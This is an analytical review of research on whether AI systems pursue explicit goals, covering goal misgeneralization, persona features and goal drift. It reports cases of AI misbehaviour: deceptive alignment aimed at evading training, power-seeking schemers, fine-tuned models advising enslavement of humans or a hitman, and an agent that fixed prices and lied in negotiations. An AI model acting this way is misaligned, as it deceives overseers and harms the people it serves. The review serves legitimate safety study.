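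Suppose a mouse has cheese on its left or right and goes toward it 80 percent of the time. The best model also gives that move a probability of 0.8, so its average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or about −0.50. Guessing between left and right gives log 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went toward the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

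A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69, because the measure depends on how unlikely the result is to be an accident, whether that result is good or bad. Doing well at an easy task earns a lower score. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a simulated grid, the best policy's score for reaching it fell, because more policies would have succeeded.

The score depends on which goal the researchers test. Any system whose actions are fully predictable gets the highest possible score for the "goal" of taking exactly those actions, so researchers have to test for outcomes beyond the actions themselves. A system can also score low because nobody tested the goal it was pursuing.

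A low score can reflect inability as well as a lack of pursuit. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it used its abilities fully:

GD = (actual − random) / (full use of abilities − random).

In one task, a language model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure the blocks any number of times, but each measurement was slightly inaccurate. Everitt and colleagues separately tested how well the model could estimate one block's height, then simulated how tall its towers would be if it always estimated that well. If random towers averaged 15 centimeters, the simulated towers averaged 17, and the model's actual towers averaged 16, the model would score 0.5.

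Most of the eight models tested in the spring of 2025 didn't fully use their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests a fairly stable disposition. But the score measures only how well a model pursues the goal in the prompt, and training to keep answers short could have made the models measure less carefully.

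Rajcic and Søgaard object that such measures depend on how researchers model the situation. If there is no cheese, or if the mouse will fall into a black hole whichever way it goes, acting at random works as well as any strategy, so MEG is zero for every mouse. That seems reasonable for a measure of evidence, since nothing a mouse does in those cases could show what its goal is. They grant that the capability-adjusted score might avoid some of these problems.

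Their example of two mice competing for cheese raises a harder problem. A mouse that sees its rival walk away from the cheese has to work out whether the rival is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other expects, and the calculation soon becomes unmanageable. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and recommend observing agents in realistic simulations. But a quantity can be hard to calculate and still be real. Once researchers have specified the goal, the options and the model of a goal-seeker, the score depends on what the system does.

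The score doesn't show how the system makes its deliveries, so the planner and the cue-follower would get the same score on any deliveries where they made the same moves. An interpretationist may need little more than a high score, but a representationalist still has to examine the system's internal workings.

Behavior may also not show which goal the system is pursuing. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether a mouse that runs to a piece of cheese wants that piece or any cheese, and whether it would still come if it could eat the cheese only later. Watching it run to the same piece every day won't answer these questions. To find out, an experimenter could swap the cheese for a different piece, delay the meal, or put a yellow sponge in the cheese's place.

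## What does each model predict in new situations?

Replacing a mouse's cheese with a yellow sponge separates yellow from cheese, two things that had always appeared together. We can run the same kind of test on a planner and on a bundle of dispositions.

Suppose engineers train two robots, a planner and a bundle, to take parcels to a depot. During training, the depot's door is always yellow and the depot is always on the main corridor. The planner learns to mark the depot on its map as its destination. The bundle learns two tendencies instead. A visible yellow door adds 2 to a place's score, being on the corridor adds 1, and the robot heads for the place with the highest total. The depot scores 3 and every other place scores less, so during training the bundle always delivers to the depot, as the planner does.

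Now someone paints the depot door gray, and the robots can also see a closet with a yellow door off the corridor. The depot scores 1 and the closet scores 2, so the bundle takes its parcel to the closet. The planner goes to the depot because its map hasn't changed.

A robot that goes to the closet could be a bundle, but it could also be a planner whose explicit goal is "yellow door". Such a planner would also have gone to the depot throughout training. Going to the closet therefore shows that a robot didn't learn to aim for the depot, but it doesn't show whether the robot has an explicit goal.

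To tell these two robots apart, the engineers lock a gate on the way to the closet. The only other route first leads away from the yellow door and goes through the kitchen. The yellow-door planner finds this route on its map and takes it. The bundle still scores the closet 2 and the kitchen 0, so it stops at the gate.

### Signs of an explicit goal

The locked gate tests whether a robot can find new means to the same end. The obstacle has to be unfamiliar, because a robot with only a bundle of dispositions might have learned a habit for getting around any obstacle it often met in training.

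The two models also predict different responses to changed beliefs. Suppose the engineers update both robots' information to place the yellow door in the east wing. The yellow-door planner sets off for the east wing at once, although nothing it can see has changed. The bundle keeps heading for the closet, because its tendencies respond only to what is in view. The lightly trained rats passed a similar test when they pressed less for pellets that had made them ill. A robot might fail only because it never took in the update, so the engineers should check that it can use the information in another task.

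The strength of a cue can also matter. Suppose the closet's paint fades, and its pull on the bundle fades in proportion. At 60 percent of the original color, the closet scores 1.2 and still beats the depot. At 40 percent it scores 0.8, and the bundle goes to the depot. The yellow-door planner keeps choosing the closet as long as it can tell that the door is yellow. If the paint is too faint for it to recognize the color, it might switch too, but the engineers could inform it that the door is yellow. That would resolve the planner's uncertainty, but the closet would still score 0.8 for the bundle.

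### How far can a bundle imitate a planner?

An engineer could fix the bundle's failure at the gate by adding a rule that gives the kitchen 3 points whenever the gate is locked. If the next test blocks the kitchen, the engineer could add another rule. For any finite list of tests, some bundle will make the same moves as the planner.

If a building has 20 doors that can each be open or locked, a bundle with a separate rule for every arrangement would need 1,048,576 rules, while the planner needs only a map, a mark and a way to search for routes.

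Engineers can use this difference in size if they choose the tests at random after training. A bundle whose rules work in only half of the arrangements has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 random tests in a row, so a robot that passes them all can almost certainly cope with more than half. But it might still be a bundle, because a few general rules, such as keeping to the left-hand wall, can work in many buildings.

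Two robots that would behave identically in every possible arrangement could still respond differently to further training. The same lesson might move the planner's mark, and so change its route everywhere, but alter only one of the bundle's million rules.

### Learned objectives

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent much like the yellow-door planner. It learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In new mazes where the doors are blue and other objects are red, it may keep going to the doors, or it may go to the red objects just as competently.

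Hubinger and his coauthors call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. They acknowledge that no general and precise definition of the term exists. Under their definition, behavior alone doesn't make something an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for ways to do so. The definition is less clear about our bundle. It also picks the option with the highest score, but it scores what it sees rather than what a plan would achieve.

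They use a toy model to show when training would produce an optimizer. Suppose a robot faces N situations that each require a different policy, and training has a total effort P to spend. Training can spend f(x) of this on building a search that contributes x in whatever situation the robot is in, and it divides the rest among the situations. Each situation then gets

(P − f(x)) / N + x.

Suppose P is 100, and a search that adds x = 5 in each situation takes f(x) = 40 to build. With 4 situations, each gets 60/4 + 5 = 20 with the search and 100/4 = 25 without it, so training favors separate habits. With 20 situations, each gets 8 with the search and 5 without it. In general, training favors the search when N is greater than f(x)/x, which is 8 here. The model makes many simplifying assumptions, as Hubinger and colleagues say, but it explains why varied training might favor planners.

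They expect an optimizer to pursue its learned objective competently in new conditions, even if its trainers intended a different one. A cleaning robot that learned to maximize the dust in its vacuum cleaner would clean floors in training, but might later vacuum up the soil from a potted plant. This prediction assumes that internal search leads to coherent objectives, and they are unsure whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

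If the engineers now train the yellow-door planner with gray depots, its objective might change to reaching the depot. It might instead learn to aim for whatever its trainers reward. Or it might learn what they reward but keep its old objective, and go to the depot only so that training will leave that objective alone. Hubinger and his coauthors call this last possibility deceptive alignment. In their example, an agent runs five times and is trained only after each of the first two runs. If it goes to its own preferred corner in the first run, training changes its objective, and it reaches that corner only once. If it goes to the trainers' corner in the first two runs, it can go to its own in the other three. To behave this way, an agent has to care about later runs, know what training is selecting for, and expect the threat of modification to end, and a robot that only steers toward a mark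 on a map does none of these things.

### Goals that depend on context

In 2022, the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory, according to which rewards during training build up many separate influences on behavior, called shards. Each shard becomes active in situations like those in which rewards strengthened it. For example, a child who has enjoyed juice acquires a juice shard. Seeing juice activates this shard, which favors plans that the child expects to lead to juice, while other shards may favor different plans.

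A shard can therefore do more than a single tendency in the bundle. While a yellow-door shard was active, a robot could plan a route through the kitchen, so the locked gate test wouldn't distinguish it from the yellow-door planner. A long detour with nothing yellow in sight might distinguish them, if the shard became inactive on the way and the robot started doing something else. Training with gray depots would strengthen whatever shards were active when the robot earned its rewards. It might add a shard for gray doors without removing the yellow-door shard, which could take over again in other buildings. But without a way to count shards or measure their strength, we can't use the theory to predict which would prevail in a particular new situation.

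The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness* distinguishes two ways an AI might be organized. A cleanly goal-directed AI has a "goal slot" and a separate engine for pursuing whatever is in it. In a messy one, goal-directed behavior comes from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires, and the AI's goals are hard to separate from its beliefs and skills. Carlsmith thinks humans are somewhere in between. People can often do a decent job of a task they have never tried before, but they also act on impulse, such as taking a cookie because they walked past the jar.

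An AI guided by distributed dispositions rather than explicit goals can be efficient. A bond trader with good rules of thumb will often do better than one who reasons explicitly about every trade, but the same rules might fail badly when trading cryptocurrency. We should therefore expect this kind of AI to do well in familiar conditions and become less reliable outside them.

Further training should also affect clean and messy AIs differently. A small change to a clean AI's goal slot would redirect all its abilities at once. In a messy AI, training might have to change many heuristics and habits of attention, and some skills might not carry over. Carlsmith compares a factory farm worker who loves the work with one who loves animals and took the job to earn money for animal charities. The second will probably do the job worse despite trying hard, because compassion interferes. *The goal guarding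 hypothesis* discusses the idea that once an AI is aiming for reward, for whatever reason, further training will improve its engine and leave its goal slot alone, since any other target would earn less reward. Carlsmith points out that this makes most sense if the AI is clean.

### Are there goals behind the behavior?

Some researchers worry that training will produce schemers, AIs that behave well only to gain power later. One argument for this is that many more goals would motivate scheming than would motivate good behavior directly. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reject both this argument and what they call goal realism, the view that an AI has an underlying goal that explains its behavior. They prefer goal reductionism, the view that an AI learns many heuristics that are activated in different contexts, and that talk of goals is a way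 of categorizing the resulting behavior.

One of their reasons is that a system with a goal slot, which could pursue any goal, has to keep a great deal of information that its current goal doesn't require. They also argue that even an explicit objective may be a poor guide to behavior. For example, a hospital program might get many plans for an operation from a language model, use a classifier to estimate how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and pick the plan with the lowest estimate. If it considers enough plans, it may pick one in which the staff keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. It won't pick a plan to avoid lawsuits by blackmailing the management, because a classifier trained on ordinary hospital plans wouldn't rate that as especially safe.

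This example shows that the goal we read into a program can differ from the one it has. The program's inner objective still matters, because "get the lowest score from this classifier" explains the endless cleaning. Similarly, the yellow-door planner's trainers might wrongly describe its goal as reaching the depot.

Belrose and Pope also discuss Fodor's question of whether a frog snaps at flies or at small black dots. Fodor thought there had to be an exact answer, and that natural selection couldn't explain it because a frog with either aim would have caught the same flies. They reply that real representations are always fuzzy. In a comment on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, David Mathers objects that a pattern of neural firing could be a real representation even if nothing determines whether it represents flies or dots. Likewise, a robot could have an explicit goal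 even if nothing determines whether that goal is the depot or a yellow door.

In another comment, Carlsmith argues that explicitly represented goals clearly help explain what people do. Someone buys a flight to New York because they want to go there and see that the flight will get them there. Matthew Barnett adds that a reductionist can still say AIs want things. Nora Belrose replies that the essay didn't mean to deny that some AIs will be well described as having goals. Elsewhere, Belrose calls goals "somewhat useful fictions" for predicting behavior in some domains.

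Goal reductionism predicts that an AI in new conditions will continue the patterns in its training data, and that further training should shift its behavior toward whatever the new data illustrate. But our robot's training data fit two patterns, going to yellow doors and going to the depot. Belrose and Pope acknowledge that it is an open question which patterns become more influential in unfamiliar situations.

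We can't predict whether the robot will go to the closet by counting the possible goals, either, because the proportion that would send it there depends on how we list them. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) compares this to drawing a random chord across a circle and asking whether it is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a point along a radius, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint. The post recommends studying the process that selects the goals.

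### What training selects

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) treats training as a process that strengthens whatever computations lead to well-rewarded behavior. It calls a computation a motivation if the computation favors actions that the AI expects to lead to a certain result. This definition describes only behavior and leaves open whether the AI contains anything like a goal slot. Even a fixed habit counts as a motivation to perform a particular action in a particular context.

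Suppose developers reward a coding agent for passing tests and for pleasing a reward model. Several motivations could lead the agent to earn the maximum reward. It might want reward for its own sake. It might be a schemer that wants long-term power and earns reward so that developers will deploy it. Or it might have a "kludge" of narrower motivations, such as passing tests when there are tests and flattering users when there are users. All three agents would behave much the same in training. After training, the reward-seeker would probably keep doing whatever seemed likely to earn reward, and the schemer would try to gain power. The behavior of the agent with the kludge would depend on its particular motivations and might not change much.

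Developers might expose a reward-seeker by credibly offering it a high reward for doing something harmful. It would accept, even knowing that they would then try to train the tendency away. An agent that wanted influence after deployment would refuse, to avoid being detected.

Further training in varied settings should make kludges less likely. When an agent has no suitable habit for a new task but knows what would earn reward, training strengthens its more general motivations. But if developers keep using the same few kinds of reward, one narrow motivation for each may be enough to earn it. This suggests that training our robots with depots of many colors in many places would favor a planner, while more deliveries to the same yellow door would do little to discourage a bundle.

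The order of training may also matter. If developers catch an agent using one form of cheating early on and penalize it, the agent may never try a subtler version that would have earned more reward. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) adds that the model leaves out an AI's own reflection on what it wants, which might influence its motivations more than anything else.

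## How have trained systems behaved in new situations?

Researchers have run real versions of the yellow-door test, first on small game-playing networks and later on language models. They have often separated cues that went together in training, but have seldom checked whether a system finds a new way to reach the same outcome.

### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a network on levels where the coin, the only source of reward, was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged enemies competently but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. They called this goal misgeneralization, because the agent kept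 its abilities but seemed to pursue a goal its trainers hadn't intended.

An agent can collect a coin by accidentally bumping into it, so its success rate can mislead. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on 50,000 test levels. Their agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of them, while a program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50 percent. They think the small difference may come from the agent's skill at avoiding lava and monsters. In one level, the coin was in plain view behind the agent, which kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

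Slightly more varied training changed the agent's behavior considerably. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 percent of training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it wherever it was. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough to make an agent go for them anywhere. These results fit the prediction that varied training discourages narrow motivations. They don't show what replaced those motivations, because a tendency to head for any visible coin would earn the reward as reliably as an explicit goal of getting the coin.

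Moving right had also always led to the end wall, so Langosco and colleagues built levels where the agent could pass through the wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept going right. The network's critic, the part that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, whether or not there was a coin. Anyone who inferred the agent's goal from these values would have wrongly expected it to stop there.

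An explicit goal of going as far right as possible would explain all this, but so would a tendency to move right, which requires no representation of a destination. To tell the two apart, researchers would need a level in which the only route to the right-hand end first leads left. Neither study reports such a test. The maze network that Mini and colleagues studied did find indirect routes to the corner it tended to head for, but it had been trained to solve mazes.

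In another of the games, the network earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys shown in the corner of the screen, which were the ones it already had. An agent that aimed to have many keys would have no reason to do this unless it misread the display, but a tendency to approach anything that looks like a key would produce this mistake. GPT-OSS-20B's detours to a useless key may have a similar explanation.

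Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way to distinguish goal misgeneralization from plain incompetence. An agent that earns little reward counts as misgeneralizing if, on average,

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ),

where τ is the path it takes, p_agt(τ) is the probability of that path for agents pursuing various rewards, and p_dev(τ) is its probability for "devices", which are policies that don't pursue any reward. In a small grid, a policy that still went to the goal's old location had a probability of 0.9999 of being an agent. A policy that had memorized one route, and got stuck when its starting point moved, had a probability of only 0.067. Like MacDermott and colleagues' measure, this test looks only at behavior, so it can't tell a planner from an equally reliable disposition bundle.

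### Narrow faults with broad effects

Language models can change in ways that have no obvious connection to their training. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant supplied insecure code without comment, then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of questions, 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. For example, it said that AIs should enslave humans, and it suggested a hitman to a user who was fed up with their husband. The rate was about 50 percent for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

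Training on secure code didn't make models broadly misaligned, and neither did training a model to comply with harmful requests. The most informative comparison used the same insecure code but had the user ask for it, for instance for educational purposes. That model did not become broadly misaligned either, so the code alone wasn't responsible. Betley and colleagues suggest that the difference came from the intention the code seemed to reveal.

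The effect also appeared in a model not made by OpenAI, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, both before and after its training as an assistant. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* cites later studies of the effect in Qwen, Gemma and Llama chat models.

The models didn't behave as if they had a single goal of doing harm. Most of GPT-4o's answers were still harmless, and the share of misaligned answers rose when it had to answer in a format like the code it had trained on. Betley and colleagues describe the harmful behavior as "diffuse, non-goal-directed". We would expect a bundle of dispositions to depend on context in this way. But none of the model's training examples were about husbands or enslaving humans, so it can't have learned each harmful habit separately, and some change must have affected many dispositions at once.

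### A feature for a bad character

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for that change inside GPT-4o. They produced the same effect by training the model on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

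The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to divide the model's activations into 2.1 million features. They picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the bad training, then steered the model with each in turn. Of the ten features that controlled the misalignment most strongly, the top one, which they named "toxic persona", was active in ordinary text mainly on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its pattern to the original GPT-4o made that model answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better.

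The feature could also reveal a change before the model's answers did. It became more active when as little as 5 percent of the training examples were bad, although the model gave no misaligned answers in the researchers' tests until the share reached 25 percent for health advice and 75 percent for code.

Retraining quickly reversed the misalignment. About 120 examples of secure code cut the misaligned share of the insecure-code model's answers to 0.1 percent, and a similar amount of good health advice cut it to 0.5 percent. But the model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so the misalignment and the coding habit were at least partly separate.

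In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering a single feature made an aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time, and could also return misaligned models almost to normal. The researchers searched a million web documents for the features' likely origins and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

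*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) summarizes a related result that Chen and colleagues reported in 2025. They found patterns, called persona vectors, for traits such as evil, flattery and a tendency to make things up. Adding a vector produces the trait, and training data, instructions and examples in a prompt can all shift the model along that vector. The vector for evil breaks down into finer features, including ones for insults, psychological manipulation and conspiracy theories.

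### Is a persona direction a goal?

A persona feature meets two of the three conditions for an explicit goal. Researchers can distinguish it from the rest of the network, and it affects what the model does. It doesn't meet the third, because it represents a kind of character rather than an end. A villain, for example, might want money, revenge or power.

The toxic persona feature is more like part of the basis of a disposition bundle than an explicit goal. It resembles the switch in the modified cue-follower, which turned on all the robot's rules without representing the pharmacy. But several such features exist, and their effects differ. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not increase its factual errors, though a feature for sarcasm and satire could. No single feature produced quite the same mix of bad behavior as any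 of the misaligned models.

Unlike the switch, a persona feature also has content, since it responds to characters in text that the model only reads. I would therefore count it as a third kind of state, a representation of a character that gives the model many dispositions at once. Similarly, a director's note to play a part as a villain doesn't mention poison, but an actor following it while improvising a scene with a rich uncle and a bottle of poison might well try to poison the uncle.

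This explains why the retraining results look like evidence for a clean goal slot. Training on a few examples changed the model's behavior across many subjects, as Carlsmith would expect if the training had changed a clean AI's goal. But a change of character could have the same broad effect without a goal slot. The persona experiments tested the effects of further training well, but they mainly scored separate answers. They therefore don't show whether a model with an active villain feature would form a harmful goal, pursue it over many steps and find another way if someone blocked its first attempt.

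### Choosing a character

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic propose a general account called the persona selection model. A language model learns to simulate many characters, real and fictional, as it learns to predict text. Developers then train it further to play one of them, the Assistant. On this view, each example in that further training is evidence of the Assistant's character. Someone who slips security flaws into code is probably malicious or careless, whereas someone who writes them on request is only being helpful. This explains why requesting the flaws made such a difference to emergent misalignment.

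In a 2023 experiment, researchers trained a model on statements that an AI assistant named Pangolin responds in German. The model saw no examples of Pangolin doing so, but when told to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German. This is somewhat like the test in which engineers tell a robot that the yellow door is in the east wing, because information changed the model's behavior without practice. But the information changed which language the character used, not how it pursued a goal it already had.

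If the Assistant is a character, it might have goals in the way characters do. It is less clear whether anything else in the system has goals. Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities. At one extreme, the network has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant to serve them. At the other, it is like an operating system that runs the Assistant but has no goals of its own.

An intermediate possibility is that a simple mechanism chooses which character to play. Suppose developers train a chatbot to keep users engaged, and the network learns to switch characters until one holds the user's attention. The system would then pursue engagement even if no character had that goal. The mechanism might not represent engagement as a goal either, in which case the pursuit would come from a bundle of dispositions made up partly of characters.

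One of their experiments suggests that the Assistant's preferences can affect text that the Assistant isn't writing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message saying that a coin flip would decide between two tasks. Heads meant a dice problem, which the model prefers, and tails meant working out how to poison a city's water. The model continued with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across 50 versions, it systematically favored the outcome it preferred, while the same model before its training as an assistant gave each side about half the probability.

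Marks and colleagues don't think this settles where the goals are. The model may have favored a result it wanted, or it may just have learned to avoid text that leads to something harmful. A coin flip between an interesting task and a boring but harmless one would help distinguish these explanations. Neither version of the experiment would show whether the model would work toward its preferred outcome if it had to do more than predict the next word.

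### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by doing things that don't serve any goal. They gave each model the same task many times and split its errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from one another. The paper defines error incoherence as variance divided by total error, so it runs from 0 to 1.

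Suppose a robot's task is to leave parcels at a door. If it always leaves them 3 meters to the right, its squared error is 9, all from bias, and its incoherence is 0. If it leaves half of them 3 meters to the left and half 3 meters to the right, its squared error is still 9, but the average position is at the door, so all the error comes from variance and its incoherence is 1. If it leaves half 2 meters to the right and half 4 meters to the right, its average squared error is 10, of which 9 comes from bias and 1 from variance, so its incoherence is 0.1.

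The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. Errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. This is partly because those questions were harder, but the pattern also held when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question.

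Size had a less consistent effect. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions and tended to be more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. Making these networks larger reduced bias faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues take this to mean that the networks learned the right target faster than they learned to keep moving toward it.

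They conclude that future AIs are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. But they think the targets in their tasks were well specified, and they worry that consistent errors will come to dominate where developers reward the wrong thing.

Critics objected mainly to the word "incoherence". *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a blog post by RobertM, argues that the technical definition has little to do with the ordinary meaning. A highly capable model could make very few errors and still get a high incoherence score if those few were inconsistent. In the discussion of the post, one of the researchers agreed that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name and that some of their claims about alignment went too far. Another defended the main result, arguing that a scheming AI would show up as bias because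 it would consistently bring about the wrong outcome. That is true only if the tests include situations in which the AI acts on its goal.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* questions the finding about longer reasoning, because a long chain of reasoning may make more answers look plausible than a short one. Attempts with longer reasoning would then vary more because of the questions, regardless of which model was answering. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the score combines failures with different causes.

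We can't use the measure to determine whether a system has an explicit goal, whatever it shows about accidents. The bundle robot takes every parcel to the yellow closet, so its errors are all bias. A planner with the right destination on its map but unreliable wheels might miss in a different direction each time, so its errors would be mostly variance. The study tested consistency across repeated attempts, which matters to a dispositionalist because a desire should show itself reliably. It didn't test whether the models could reach the same end by new means.

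### Keeping to an end over long tasks

In Vending-Bench, an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business, sometimes for more than 20 million tokens. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that capable models make a profit in most runs. But every model has some runs in which it enters a "meltdown" loop and rarely recovers. These loops show no clear connection with how much of the model's context window (the text it can take in at once) is filled, so running out of memory alone doesn't seem to explain them.

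An agent's goal can also change while it keeps working competently, which researchers call goal drift. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes a stock-trading simulation in which recent language models had to maximize a hedge fund's profits. They kept to this goal well even under pressure to abandon it. But when the researchers gave them a record of a weaker agent that had drifted, they often continued its drift.

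A pattern of past behavior can therefore override a written goal. One explanation, based on the persona selection model, is that the record is evidence of what sort of trader is acting. Another is that the models may have tended to continue whatever they saw. The experiment tested whether the agents would keep pursuing a goal and whether a misleading context could draw them away from it, but it didn't determine which explanation was right.

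*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that drift is hard to catch because it builds up gradually from actions that each look reasonable, and because an agent with a plan won't necessarily carry it out. *The Horizon Gap* also identifies compaction as a cause of drift. In compaction, an agent's software saves space by replacing the record of a long task with a shorter one, which may leave out something that was guiding the agent. An agent whose only explicit goal is a sentence in that record could lose the goal without any change to its network.

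None of these studies isolates the search for new means. Marks and colleagues come closest, reporting that Claude Opus 4.6, told to maximize profits in a simulated business, fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. The model evidently used more than one means to the end, but it had surely read about price-fixing, and nobody had blocked an honest route to see what it would do instead. A better test would block the agent's usual method partway through a long task, leaving only one other way to reach the end, which nothing in its instructions or its record suggests.
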